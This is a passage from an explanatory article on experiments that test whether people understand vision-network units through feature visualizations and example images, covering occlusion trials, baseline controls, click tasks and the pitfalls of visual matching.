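Borowski and colleagues also divided the experts by how much they knew about feature visualization. When the reference images were feature visualizations, experts who knew more scored lower in Experiment I and higher in Experiment II. This reversal probably means nothing, because some of the subgroups contained only one person. Computational neuroscientists and machine learning researchers had very similar scores. Borowski and colleagues had thought the neuroscientists might do better, since many of them work with images that strongly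 activate neurons in monkeys or rodents.

We would learn little about how people make their choices even from a precise finding that experts and non-experts score equally well. Experts know how networks work in general, but they know no more than anyone else about what a randomly chosen channel responds to. Ruth can notice that all the references contain eyes without knowing what a channel is.

### What attention checks can detect

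Participants in Experiment II missed only 13 of 736 catch trials, or about 2%, so Borowski and colleagues kept everybody's data.

This level of attention is harder to maintain online, where people may click at random to finish quickly. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore used several filters in their 2023 experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They admitted only workers with at least 2,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 99%. Participants then had to solve at least five hand-picked practice trials within a few attempts. Besides applying the rules on catch trials and minimum time, the researchers rejected anyone who spent less than 15 seconds on the instructions, took more than 2,500 seconds in total, or chose the upper or the lower image in more than 90% of trials.

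These filters work well against guessing. Someone who guesses has a 19% chance of getting at least four of five catch trials right. Their chance of also getting all five practice trials right within three attempts, guessing afresh each time, is less than 2%. The researchers rejected 43% of the responses they collected.

Paul would pass all these checks, because he reads the instructions, takes his time and chooses the image that looks most like the references. In Borowski and colleagues' catch trials, one query is a copy of a reference, so matching is the best possible strategy. Ruth would pass too, but she doesn't need her theory about eyes to do so. A program that looks for the closest match would also get these trials right.

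Zimmermann and colleagues used hand-picked catch trials that they describe as "fairly obvious", but this description doesn't specify what made them obvious. If it was because the positive query looked very much like the references, the trials would again favour people who match images by appearance. The practice trials could have a similar effect, because participants had to keep trying until their way of choosing worked on easy examples. Someone who looked for a subtle common feature and failed might then have tried comparing colours.

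Excluding careless participants is still worthwhile, because random answers pull every unit's score towards 50% and would make clear units look obscure. But a high score on catch trials rules out only carelessness as an explanation of the main results. Carelessness usually lowers scores, so it was already an unlikely explanation for high ones.

### Rules and remembered examples

Some people learn a category by working out a rule that defines it. Others remember examples and judge each new item by how similar it is to them. Herzog and Goldwater (2025), in *Evidence for rule versus exemplar learning strategies as stable individual differences*, point out that both strategies can lead to near-perfect scores during training. Researchers can tell them apart only with a transfer test, which uses new items for which the two strategies give different answers.

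One of their tasks, adapted from an earlier study, used invented words. Participants learned to sort 12 of them into plants and animals, with feedback after each answer. Words that ended in "t" were plants and words that ended in "k" were animals, but nobody told the participants this. A person could get every answer right by noticing the last letter or by memorising all 12 words.

The participants then sorted 12 new words and four old ones without feedback. There were four new words of each of these types:

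| New word | Answer from the last letter | Answer from resemblance |
|---|---|---|
| An old word with its ending swapped, such as "lonsint" instead of "lonsink" | Plant | Animal |
| An unfamiliar beginning with "t" or "k" at the end | Correct | No clear answer |
| An old word with "g" at the end | No clear answer | Same category as the old word |

Herzog and Goldwater scored the first two types, eight words in all. Someone who used the last letter should get all eight right. Someone who went by resemblance should get the four swapped words wrong and guess on the other four, scoring about two. The researchers counted anyone with at least seven correct answers as a rule learner. A person guessing on all eight words would score that high only 3.5% of the time.

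The researchers analysed the answers of 80 people who had got at least 75% right in the last round of training. Only 20 were rule learners. The other 60 had learned to sort the original words reasonably well without showing that they knew what separated plants from animals. When asked for the rule afterwards, 22 of the 80 could state at least part of it, which is close to the 20 who had passed the test for rule learning.

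The standard activation-prediction trial resembles the training part of this experiment. The positive query looks like the reference images that strongly activate the unit and usually also contains whatever activates it, so Ruth and Paul choose the same image. They would disagree about a photograph of a dog's back with no eye visible, which is the equivalent of a word like "lonsint".

The proportion of rule learners, 20 in 80, doesn't apply to image networks. It varied by task even among Herzog and Goldwater's own participants. There were 36 rule learners among the 82 people in another task, which was to sort pairs of shapes by whether the two shapes shared a form or a colour. People who found the rule in one task were only somewhat more likely to find it in the other (r = 0.25).

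Some of the 60 may also have been looking for a rule. Partway through the study, the researchers started asking people what they had been trying to do. Of the 44 who answered about the invented words, 12 had looked for a rule and found it, and 19 had looked without success. Only ten said they had neither looked for a rule nor found one. So a person who ends up matching examples may have started by looking for a rule, as Ruth did. In activation prediction, this could happen whenever a unit doesn't respond to anything people have a name for.

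People can also find a rule that fits every example and is still wrong. In *Individual differences in learning and transfer* (McDaniel, Cahill and colleagues, 2014), participants learned to predict one number from another. Herzog and Goldwater repeated the task. The correct answers formed a V, lowest at an input of 100. During training, the inputs ranged only from 80 to 120, and the correct answers never rose above about 54. The test included inputs as high as 150, for which the correct answer was about 120.

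Of the 71 people whose results Herzog and Goldwater analysed, 43 made fairly flat predictions that stayed within the range they had seen. Sixteen continued the V. The remaining 12 predicted a regular wave, which fitted the training examples as well as the V did. The researchers counted them as rule learners because they had clearly worked out a pattern. The equivalent in activation prediction would be someone who decides that a unit responds to dogs' noses when it really responds to their eyes. The standard trial would give this person the same high score as Ruth, even though they aren't matching pictures by their general look.

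The activation-prediction format may encourage people to look for rules because it shows strongly activating images together. Herzog and Goldwater describe an earlier experiment in which rule learners tended to discover how the parts of a picture were related when successive examples usually came from the same category, and to rely on superficial features when the categories alternated. The order made no difference to people who went by individual examples. Seeing nine strongly activating images side by side should make it even easier to find what they share. But the references also stay visible, so people who want to match new images to them don't have to remember anything.

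The instructions gave participants no reason to look for a rule rather than just match images. Zimmermann and colleagues asked which images fit together, so that participants didn't need to know what the task was about. They also avoided telling people to pay attention to colours or shapes, because this could have influenced the results. That was sensible for measuring what people do without guidance.

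Asking people about their strategy more often can reveal changes that a single interview at the end would obscure. Gouravajhala, Wahlheim and McDaniel (2020), in *Individual and age differences in block-by-block dynamics of category learning strategies*, asked participants after every block of training how far they were using rules or examples. In activation prediction, the best strategy may differ from unit to unit, so researchers might have to ask after individual trials. But the question could prompt people to look for rules. To avoid this, Herzog and Goldwater asked about strategy only after all the learning tasks were over.

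## Does accuracy survive when both choices are the same photograph with a different part covered?

In the standard trial, Paul chooses between two different photographs, and one usually looks more like the references. He loses most of this advantage when both query images are copies of one photograph, each with a different part covered. Zimmermann and colleagues ran this experiment in 2021 to see whether feature visualizations help people predict the effect of an intervention. It also tests how well people do when they can't just compare the overall look of two pictures.

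### Two copies of one photograph

The unit that responds only to dog snouts can be tested with two copies of a photograph of a dog on a lawn. A square covers the snout in the first copy and part of the lawn in the second. The second copy activates the unit more, so it is the positive query. Someone who looks for snouts will choose it, but someone who looks for grass will choose the first copy, because it shows more of the lawn. Looking for grass gave 90% accuracy on extreme photographs in the earlier example, but it gives the wrong answer here.

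Resemblance can still help in some trials. If Paul looks for brown fur, he will choose the copy that shows more of the dog, which is correct unless the second square covers a large furry part of the dog that the unit ignores.

To make the query images, Zimmermann and colleagues searched about 600,000 ImageNet photographs for those that activated each unit most. They covered part of each chosen photograph with a square patch in the average colour of the pixels beneath it. The patch measured 90 × 90 pixels, which is 40% of the picture's width and 16% of its area. From all possible positions, they chose the one that left the activation lowest for the negative query and the one that left it highest for the positive query. The two patches could overlap.

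They tested 18 of the 45 units from Experiment I, two from each of the network's nine main blocks. Each participant saw one of five kinds of reference:

- nine feature visualizations
- nine natural exemplars
- five natural exemplars and four feature visualizations
- nine natural exemplars, blurred except for the square region that best preserved the unit's activation
- no references at all

None of the sets included weakly activating images. For each kind of reference, the researchers analysed data from 50 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, who each judged every unit once and completed three catch trials. The researchers used ten photographs per unit, so five people judged each photograph with each kind of reference. The instructions described the positive query as the image that a machine "favored" more. Participants got feedback during practice but not in the main trials.

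Two experts, Zimmermann and Borowski themselves, also judged all ten photographs for every unit under all five conditions.

### How much did the references help?

| References | Online participants | Experts | Online participants' time per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature visualizations | 67% (± 4) | 69% (± 5) | 7.1 seconds |
| Natural exemplars | 67% (± 3) | 73% (± 3) | 6.1 seconds |
| Both kinds | 67% (± 3) | 68% (± 4) | 7.8 seconds |
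| Blurred natural exemplars | 66% (± 3) | 70% (± 4) | 9.0 seconds |
| None | 60% (± 3) | 62% (± 3) | 3.9 seconds |

The margins are two standard errors. The published paper's abstract gives 68% for feature visualizations, but its main text and the project page give 67%. The main text also gives a margin of ± 5 for one of the alternatives, while the abstract gives ± 3. Neither difference affects the conclusions.

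All four kinds of reference raised online participants' accuracy by six or seven percentage points, and their sensitivity ($d'$) from 0.36 to about 0.62. Participants did significantly better with each kind than with no references, but the four kinds didn't differ significantly from each other. The margin of error on the difference between natural exemplars and feature visualizations is about five percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a modest advantage for either.

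Surprisingly, people did no better with blurred reference photographs than with ordinary ones. The blurred references showed the most important region of each example, which should have helped anyone who couldn't tell whether the snout or the grass mattered. The blur may have made the examples harder to recognise, which would also explain why people took longest in this condition. Or the region, which covered 16% of the picture, may still have contained too many things that could have mattered.

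The experts scored only one to six points higher than the online participants, even though they had designed the task, had already labelled the main object in each photograph, and saw the same photographs again in each condition. This small gap makes it unlikely that lack of effort explains the online participants' poor scores.

### What can people guess from the photograph alone?

In Experiment I, people without references performed close to chance. Here they scored 60%, so the covered photographs themselves must contain clues. To find out what these might be, Zimmermann and colleagues tested four simple rules that use neither the references nor any information about the unit:

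| Rule | Which copy it chooses | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Centre | The one whose patch is further from the centre | 49% |
| Main object | The one whose patch hides less of the most prominent object | 63% |
| Variance | The one whose patch covers the more uniform region, such as blue sky | 63% |
| Saliency | The one whose patch covers the region people are less likely to look at | 61% |

For the variance rule, the researchers calculated the standard deviation of the covered pixels. For the saliency rule, they used DeepGaze IIE, a model that predicts where people look in a picture. Three of the researchers applied the main-object rule by hand. They were often unsure which object was the main one, or whether there was one, and the team replaced those answers with random guesses.

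The 63% for the main-object rule averages the three researchers' individual scores. When Zimmermann and colleagues took a majority vote instead, the rule's accuracy rose to 70%, higher than online participants achieved with any references. Random guesses still affected 58 of the 180 trials, so the rule must have been right at least three quarters of the time on photographs with a clear main object.

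These rules make sense because networks that classify objects need units that respond to objects and their parts, and a patch of empty sky is unlikely to contain what such a unit responds to. Someone who knows this about networks, or who just assumes that a machine responds more strongly when the dog is visible, can beat chance without knowing anything about the particular unit.

The 67% is therefore weak evidence of understanding when we compare it with 50%. The better comparison is with the 60% that people scored without references. Suppose that the references reveal the answer in a share $k$ of trials and that people otherwise do as well as they would have done without them. Then

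$$k+(1-k)\times 0.60=0.67,$$

which gives a $k$ of about 0.18. On this simple account, the references made the difference between guessing and knowing in fewer than one trial in five.

### Did people follow these rules?

Zimmermann and colleagues used Cohen's kappa to check whether people and the rules made the same choices. A kappa of 0 means that two observers agree only as often as chance predicts, and 1 means that they always agree. Chance agreement was close to 50% in this experiment, so a kappa of 0.40 means that two observers chose the same copy in about 70% of trials.

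| References | Agreement between participants | With the saliency rule | With the variance rule | With the centre rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature visualizations | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Natural exemplars | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| Both kinds | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.15 | −0.01 |
| Blurred natural exemplars | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| None | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.18 | −0.04 |

The researchers left out the main-object rule because it had no clear answer for about a third of the photographs. Of the other three rules, the saliency rule agreed most with people's choices in every condition, and the centre rule hardly agreed with them.

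In every condition, participants also agreed more with the saliency rule than with each other. This can happen when people share a tendency but follow it inconsistently, since the rule applies it every time. But the tendency to keep conspicuous regions visible can't explain all the agreement between participants. With natural exemplars, people made the same choice as the rule about 70% of the time. If their departures from the rule had been unrelated, two participants would have agreed in 58% of trials (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), but they agreed in about two thirds.

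People without references also agreed more often than the same calculation predicts, in about 64% of trials rather than 55%. They must have shared other assumptions about what a machine would favour, such as a preference for seeing the main object. Participants with references could have made these assumptions too, so their extra agreement may not come from what they learned from the references.

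There is no sign that the references taught people to ignore conspicuous but irrelevant regions. If they had, we would expect people with references to agree less with the saliency rule than people without them. Agreement was instead slightly higher with natural exemplars (0.40, compared with 0.32), although the difference could be due to chance. Following the rule isn't always a mistake, though. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that the network may have learned to use the same parts of a picture that people look at, in which case the conspicuous region is often the right answer.

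People who saw feature visualizations agreed least with each other, although they were as accurate as people who saw photographs. The researchers suspect that people are used to photographs and so tend to notice the same things in them. Two people who see the same feature visualization may form quite different ideas of the unit.

### When were the trials easier?

Accuracy varied more between units than between kinds of reference. People did very well on a few units and close to average on many others, but clearly worse than chance on one pooling unit from the second block. Careless guessing would produce a score near chance, so people must have systematically preferred the wrong region, perhaps because the unit responded to something in the background.

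Zimmermann and colleagues also measured how much the two patches differed in their effect. If $a_+$ and $a_-$ are the activations of the positive and negative query and $a_0$ is the activation of the uncovered photograph, the relative difference is

$$\frac{a_+-a_-}{a_0}.$$

Accuracy tended to rise with this difference. The rank correlations ranged from 0.43 to 0.60 for units from the pooling branches, depending on the references, but were all below 0.25 for units from the 3 × 3 branches. Each accuracy score in this analysis came from only five people, so the scores were noisy, which would have weakened the correlations.

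In the pooling branches, accuracy rose with the activation difference even for people who saw no references. They couldn't have recognised the unit's feature, so the trials with large differences must have been easier to guess. For example, covering the only object in a photograph may remove most of the activation, and a person with no information would also avoid choosing that version. The rise in accuracy is therefore not enough to show that people understood the unit.

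### Moving the second patch off the background

In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) used a similar task to test MACO, a new way of making feature visualizations. An image is a sum of waves, each with a strength and a position. MACO fixes the strengths at their average in natural photographs and adjusts only the positions, which stops fine-grained patterns from dominating the image.

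In a pilot with 42 people, Fel and colleagues placed the patches as Zimmermann and colleagues had. Participants without references chose correctly in 83% of trials, compared with 60% in the earlier experiment. The second patch often landed on the background, which made the answer obvious. Using units from the output layer probably made this problem worse. Each of those units stands for a category such as "peacock" or "broccoli", so picking the photograph where the object is still visible is close to the correct rule. That rule works less well for units in the middle of a network, which may respond to a texture or a small part.

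In the main experiment, the second patch instead covered an object from another category or a different part of the same object. Participants had to decide which object or part mattered to the unit. In the negative query, the patch stayed where it reduced the activation most.

The researchers recruited 191 people and analysed data from 174 of them. *Sparks of Explainability* reports the same data. Participants saw MACO images with or without a mask that hid unimportant areas, images made with the older method from *Feature Visualization*, or no reference images. Each participant completed 57 trials, which covered 19 categories in each of three networks (VGG16, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer).

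Compared with having no references, both versions of MACO raised the odds of a correct choice, by a factor of about 2.0 with the mask and 2.5 without it (0.69 and 0.92 in log-odds). Someone who would otherwise score 60% would score 75% with the mask or 79% without it. The difference between the two versions wasn't significant. People found the vision transformer significantly harder to predict than the other two networks.

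Fel and colleagues found no significant effect of the older images, whereas Zimmermann and colleagues had found a significant one. Both experiments are still consistent with a small benefit. Fel and colleagues' estimates imply that the older images raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.26, and the rise from 60% to 67% in Zimmermann and colleagues' experiment is an increase of 0.30.

MACO may have helped people more without teaching them which features the network uses. If one patch covers a peacock and the other covers a different object, someone who recognises a peacock in the visualization can choose the photograph where the peacock is still visible. The word "peacock" might have helped them just as much. Trials in which both patches covered parts of the same object are a better test, but Fel and colleagues don't report those results separately. They also didn't test natural exemplars,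 so we can't tell whether MACO images would have been more useful than photographs.

The 17 excluded people had scored significantly below chance, which in 57 trials means 21 or fewer correct answers. If all 191 people had guessed, we would expect only about six to score that low. Some may have misread the question and picked the image that activated the unit less. Others may have had a consistent but wrong idea of what the network responds to, and removing them would make people's understanding look better than it was.

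Later work still uses this kind of test. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) report that their visualizations did best in a study that followed the earlier protocol. In one task of their main study, 58 participants rated how well a visualization matched the image patches that most activated a neuron. Görgün et al. acknowledge that this task encourages a visual match.

### What does covering part of an image show?

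When both choices are the same photograph with a different part covered, the patches must cause any difference in activation, whereas with two different photographs, any difference between them could be the cause. So if people choose correctly more often than they would by guessing, they have some idea of which region matters.

The patch is too large for people's choices to show precisely what they know about the unit. A patch over a dog's face hides the eyes, snout and fur together, so Ruth, who thinks the unit responds to eyes, will choose the same copy as someone who thinks it responds to snouts. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that the patch's fixed size and shape limit how precisely it can cover what drives the unit.

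The patch can also be too small. If a unit responds to fur and fur fills the photograph, the patch covers about the same amount of fur wherever it is placed. A participant who knows that the unit responds to fur would then have little basis for choosing between the two copies. When the two patches overlap, the copies differ even less.

Another problem is that a photograph with a flat square in it isn't a natural image, and the network may respond to the square itself. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) describes a case where masking any small part of a photograph made convolutional networks choose the wrong class. The networks seemed to rely on the pattern of the mask instead of what remained visible. In a medical example from *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026), covering unimportant regions pushed a model towards "healthy" even though the tumour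 was still in view.

Zimmermann and colleagues checked whether covering part of a photograph disrupted the network by comparing its five most likely classes before and after. The two lists agreed for 97.8% of the images, so a single patch doesn't seem to have disrupted the network much. But this check only used the network's final output, and an individual unit's activation could change considerably while the list of likely classes stayed similar.

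Both copies contain a patch of the same size, so some of its effects should cancel out, but those that depend on its position won't. For instance, a unit that responds to straight edges may respond to the border of the square patch, which stands out more against some backgrounds than others. The positive query could then be the copy with the more visible border, and a person who knew exactly how the unit responds to ordinary photographs might still choose the other one.

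The clicking task that Colin and colleagues use doesn't ask people to choose between two copies of a photograph, but it has some of the same problems. They score each click against a heatmap made with RISE, a method that covers random parts of an image and records how the response changes, so the correct answer still depends on covered images. They give a click 0.5 if it lands where the heatmap has its average value, and call this chance. But someone who always clicked on the main object could score above 0.5 if features usually respond to objects, just as the main-object rule did better than chance on the covered photographs.

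### Why did accuracy fall from 92% to 67%?

With natural exemplars as references, people scored 92% in Experiment I and 67% on the covered photographs. The experiments differed in several other ways, so the difference of 25 percentage points can't be attributed to overall resemblance alone.

Zimmermann and colleagues measured the effect of one group of changes when they repeated the older task on Amazon Mechanical Turk, with 130 participants for each kind of reference. They used nine of the original units, all from the 3 × 3 branches. This gives a fairer comparison:

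| References | Two different photographs, online | Two covered copies, online |
|---|---|---|
| Natural exemplars | 84% (± 3) | 67% (± 3) |
| Feature visualizations | 65% (± 3) | 67% (± 4) |

Accuracy with natural exemplars was already eight points lower online than in the laboratory when the photographs were uncovered. The online participants did fewer trials and, unlike those in Experiment I, hadn't been chosen for familiarity with convolutional networks.

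When the task changed, accuracy with feature visualizations didn't fall, but the 19-point advantage of natural exemplars disappeared. We would expect this if photographs had helped mainly because they looked like the positive query, since two copies of one photograph resemble the references almost equally. The loss of that advantage is the experiment's best evidence that resemblance mattered. The similar scores with feature visualizations don't mean that the visualizations were equally informative in both tasks, because people could reach 60% on the covered photographs without any references.

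The gap between the two activations is also probably smaller than in the standard trial, because a covered copy of a strongly activating photograph may still activate the unit quite strongly. Under the earlier formula for Ruth's accuracy, someone who scores 84% on the standard trial has a $d'$ of 1.41. If the gap were half as large and their knowledge stayed the same, their $d'$ would be 0.70 and they would score 69%. Zimmermann and colleagues don't report how the gaps in the two tasks compare, so a smaller gap could explain much of the fall from 84% to 67%.

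Participants in Experiment I also saw weakly activating references and got feedback after every trial, while the people who judged covered photographs had neither. To isolate the effect of resemblance, researchers would have to keep the references, feedback and activation gap the same and change only whether the two queries came from one photograph or two.

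## Which controls separate knowledge of the unit from visual matching?

Covering parts of a single photograph is one of several ways to stop visual matching from giving the right answer. In the table, "run" means researchers have tried the control on parts of a vision network, and "proposed" means it is still only an idea.

| Control | What it holds constant | Confound it removes or measures | What it leaves open | Status |
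|---|---|---|---|---|
| No references | Query images | Clues in the query images themselves | What people take from the references | Run |
| Neutral references instead of strongly activating ones | Query images and weakly activating references | Elimination | How people use the real references | Run |
| Another unit's references | Query images and format | General assumptions about what activates a unit | How people use the right references | Proposed |
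| Same-category images | Kind of object | Recognising the object | Background, colour and pose | Run, with approximate matches |
| Matched foils | Resemblance to the references | Overall resemblance | Resemblance that the measure misses | Proposed |
| Greyscale or texture-altered queries | Most of the image | Colour or texture | All other cues | Proposed for units, run on whole networks |
| Queries from another dataset | References | Backgrounds and compositions typical of the first dataset | Resemblance that survives the change | Proposed |
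| Edited images | The rest of the photograph | Everything the edit leaves alone | Side effects of the edit | Run by programs, proposed for people |
| Covered patches | The photograph | Differences between two photographs | A preference for conspicuous regions | Run |
| Less extreme queries | References | Shared extremes and ceiling effects | Whether errors come from vague knowledge or matching | Run on two networks |
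| Clicking on a region | A single query image | Elimination | Matching one region to another | Run |
| Describing in words | No query image at all | Elimination | Describing how the examples look | Run |
| Checking a description on all kinds of images | The description | Testing only the strongest images | Whether people use the description when they choose | Run |
| Regression with conflicting pairs | Similarity, by calculation | Measured resemblance | Resemblance that the measure misses | Proposed |

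### Replacing the references

Removing the references shows how much people can guess from the query images alone. Without references, they did little better than chance on whole photographs and scored 60% on covered ones. But this control also removes the weakly activating references, so it can't show how much those references help people rule out the wrong answer.

As a control, Colin and colleagues kept the weakly activating references but replaced the strongly activating ones. They ranked 50,000 photographs by how strongly each activated the unit and took the replacements from around rank 25,000. These photographs should reveal almost nothing about what the unit responds to, so anyone who relied on knowing what activates it should have scored about 50%.

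People scored 60.0% for units of ResNet-50 (62 participants, 2,480 trials) and 53.6% for units of the vision transformer ViT-B/32 (46 participants, 1,840 trials), both significantly above chance. In one of the original trials, it was easy to see from the weakly activating references that the unit didn't respond to corn, but hard to say what the strongly activating ones had in common. If people beat chance only by elimination, they recognised the negative query in about 20% of trials for ResNet-50 and 7% for the transformer.

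Colin and colleagues conclude that raw scores from different networks aren't comparable. In the 2023 comparison of nine models, people scored 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. Subtracting the new baselines reverses the order, because ResNet-50 is 23 points above its baseline and ViT-B/32 is about 26 points above its baseline.

The reversal depends on how one corrects for the baseline. The calculation used earlier for covered photographs corrects for it differently, by estimating the share of trials in which the strongly activating references reveal the answer. It gives 58% for ResNet-50 and 57% for the transformer, so the two networks are nearly tied. The control is therefore good evidence that the original three-point lead means little, but it only weakly supports the conclusion that the transformer's units are easier to understand.

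Researchers could also show people the references of another unit, chosen at random. If people still score above 50%, strongly activating photographs must have something in common across units, such as a large object in the centre.

A more demanding version would pair two units with similar-looking references. Suppose one unit responds to dogs' eyes and another to dogs' floppy ears, so the strongly activating references for both show dogs. Participants see the references for the ear unit but choose between query images for the eye unit. Paul should do about as well as before, because the references still show brown, furry animals. Ruth would look for floppy ears, so she should do worse whenever the positive query shows eyes but no floppy ears. If participants' scores don't fall, the general look of a dog was probably enough to choose correctly.

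### Choosing a wrong answer that looks right

Elimination is easiest when the weakly activating images show a different kind of object. *Local vs distributed representations* (Colin, Goetschalckx and others, 2024) gives the example of a trial whose weakly activating reference images show monkeys.

The researchers therefore tried to match the categories of the strongly and weakly activating images. They used 80 units of ResNet-50, most of them from the 2023 comparison. For each trial, they searched the 400 least activating photographs for ten whose ImageNet labels had the same distribution as those of the strongly activating references. If they couldn't find ten, they moved to broader labels in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. They could go up three levels, for example from Norfolk terrier to terrier, then hunting dog, then dog.

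| Images | Neurons | Dictionary features |
|---|---|---|
| No category control | 78.8% (± 1.5) | 83.5% (± 1.4) |
| Approximately matched categories | 76.2% (± 1.6) | 85.1% (± 1.4) |

The researchers computed the dictionary features as combinations of channels to separate different patterns that activate the same neuron. They analysed data from 138 participants without the category control and 133 with it. The margins are 95% confidence intervals.

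Accuracy for neurons fell by only 2.6 points. The difference between the two experiments was not significant in a statistical model that allowed for answers from the same person or about the same unit being related, though it would slightly exceed the margin of error if every answer were independent. Accuracy did fall sharply for neurons in the last of the network's four main parts, where the researchers had expected category to matter most because later units respond more to particular kinds of object.

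The small overall effect doesn't show that recognising objects rarely helps. ImageNet's validation set has 50 photographs in each of 1,000 categories, so a random selection of 400 would contain fewer than one photograph per category on average. Exact matches must have been rare, and the researchers' analysis lists only the three broader levels, so a terrier and a greyhound could count as matched although they look different. The researchers judged the control only partly successful.

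A stricter test would use two query images from the same exact category, such as one Norfolk terrier facing the camera and another facing away. Knowing that the unit responds to something about terriers would not help Paul choose between them. The backgrounds could still differ, though, so he might succeed by choosing the terrier on grass.

A matched foil is a negative query that resembles the references as much as the positive query does, so it controls for appearance directly. Researchers could find one with $\Delta$, the similarity program's measure of which set of references an image resembles more. If the positive query shows a terrier and has a $\Delta$ of 0.35, they would look for a photograph, perhaps of a brown horse's flank, that also has a $\Delta$ of about 0.35 but barely activates the unit.

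The search will work better with more photographs to choose from, so the foil shouldn't be limited to the bottom 20 or even the bottom 400. It could come from anywhere below the median. If activations follow a bell curve, as assumed earlier, a foil at the median would halve the gap on the easiest trials, from 7.2 to 3.6 standard deviations. Ruth, with errors of one standard deviation, would still choose correctly 99% of the time.

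Paul may compare images differently from the program, for example by looking for the single closest reference instead of considering all nine. Researchers should therefore match the foil on similarity to its closest reference as well as on average similarity, and check the match with several similarity measures. Even then, people might notice a resemblance that none of the measures capture.

### Changing the query images

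Another option is to remove a particular cue. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) gives tests of shape against texture as an example of applying methods from human perception research to networks. With single units, removing a cue can change the correct answer. A colour-sensitive unit may activate much less for a greyscale photograph than for the original, so researchers have to measure the unit's activation again.

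Greyscale queries give the clearest test when the unit's activations hardly change without colour. If people do worse on greyscale queries for such a unit, they were probably relying on colour even though it hardly affects the unit. Greyscale pictures might also be harder to recognise, but this should matter little, since people in Burgert and colleagues' experiment kept at least 96% of their accuracy without colour. If the unit does depend on colour, a lower score could just mean that people correctly looked for colour.

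Smoothing away texture is a less precise control. It also removes small details, so a participant who looks for eyes may fail because the eyes are no longer visible. If outlines and backgrounds stay intact, participants can still match those.

Query images from another dataset would change many incidental details at once. If ImageNet's dogs tend to appear on lawns, researchers could use indoor photographs, where matching grass would help little. The positive query would still have to activate the unit strongly, which may not happen if the new images are sketches or paintings. The new dataset would also have its own regularities. Indoor dogs might often lie on brown rugs, for example, and then someone could again do well by matching brown.

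Researchers can run a more specific test by editing a photograph. If they close the terrier's eyes and change nothing else, Ruth would predict a much weaker activation, while Paul would predict almost no change. If they instead turn the brown fur white and leave the eyes open, their predictions would swap. Researchers could also add eyes to a cushion to see whether people expect the unit to respond without a dog.

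Programs already run tests of this kind. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025) describes MAIA, an automated agent that can generate or edit images while working out what a neuron responds to. People could predict the unit's activations for similar images, and their predictions could be checked against the measured activations.

An edit can follow the exact outline of an eye and, unlike a square patch, leaves no flat square behind. But the editor may accidentally change other things, such as the shading around the eye, and the network could respond to changes that people can't see. Researchers should therefore also edit something irrelevant, such as the collar, and check that the activation stays about the same. They also need a hypothesis about the unit to know what to edit. If the hypothesis is wrong, both Ruth and Paul may fail for reasons mostly unrelated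 to how they choose.

### Asking people to click or describe

Participants can't answer the clicking task by elimination because there is only one query image. Colin and colleagues (2026) showed participants nine strongly activating images, each with a heatmap of where the feature responded, and a feature visualization. Participants then clicked where they thought the feature would appear in a new image. The instructions included a warning that the feature might not concern the main object.

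The researchers tested features that sparse autoencoders had extracted from six vision transformers. They chose 559 ImageNet photographs and, for each model, the three features that contributed most to its classification of each photograph. This gave 1,677 trials per model and between 545 and 1,305 different features. In the second task, which covered about 300 features per model, people wrote one sentence about a feature and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Across both tasks, the researchers analysed 13,400 answers from 377 people.

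To score a click, they took the heatmap's value at that point and found its percentile $p$, the share of the heatmap with a lower value. If $p_\mu$ is the percentile of the heatmap's average value, the score is

$$s=\begin{cases}\dfrac{p}{2p_\mu} & \text{if } p<p_\mu,\\[2ex] \dfrac12+\dfrac{p-p_\mu}{2(1-p_\mu)} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A click on the highest value scores 1. Colin and colleagues treat 0.5 as chance, but someone who clicks at random doesn't score 0.5 on every heatmap. Their average is

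$$0.75-0.5\,p_\mu.$$

If a feature responds only in a small region, most of the heatmap lies below its average. Random clicks score 0.35 when the average is at the 80th percentile and 0.55 when it is at the 40th, so a score slightly above 0.5 isn't always better than random clicking.

This flaw probably doesn't explain the researchers' finding that people located features more accurately in models whose features responded in smaller regions. Random clicks score lower on such features, so the flaw would lower those models' scores.

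They scored descriptions in two ways. One was the similarity between a person's words and cropped parts of the nine example images, according to CLIP. Pairing descriptions with the wrong features gave an average of 0.19. The other was how closely different people's descriptions of the same feature agreed, according to a program that compares the meaning of sentences. The table gives the median for each model, with click scores multiplied by 100:

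| Model | Clicks | Clicks, other heatmap method | Fit between words and examples | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 69.2 | 0.274 | 0.493 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 73.8 | 0.273 | 0.519 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 64.9 | 0.259 | 0.433 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 72.4 | 0.260 | 0.458 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 72.2 | 0.266 | 0.440 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 57.8 | 0.253 | 0.443 |

When the researchers scored the same clicks with a different kind of heatmap, every model's score fell by 6 to 14 points. ViT-B stayed first, but ViT-S dropped from second to fourth. Click scores therefore depend partly on which kind of heatmap defines the right answer.

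Paul could still do well at clicking. He would see brown fur in the highlighted parts of the references and click on the brownest, furriest part of the new image. If the unit responds to eyes, his click may land on the dog's face or on its back. Whether it counts as good depends on how far the heatmap spreads. A program could measure how well this strategy works by clicking on the region that looks most like the highlighted ones.

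The choice of query images also helps a participant who is only matching visually. Each feature had contributed strongly to the model's classification of its query photograph, so it was always present and was probably often on the object that gives the photograph its label. Participants never had to decide that a feature was absent. Adding some photographs without the feature, and a "not here" button, would test whether they can.

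Descriptions are harder to produce by visual matching alone, because people have to put something into words, but those words are scored against the example images. If a participant writes "brown fur" and most of the cropped examples contain brown fur, the description scores well even if the unit responds to eyes. Agreement between participants has the same weakness, since ten people who all notice the fur will agree. To test a description, researchers need to check whether it predicts the unit's response to other images.

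### Why the strongest images aren't enough

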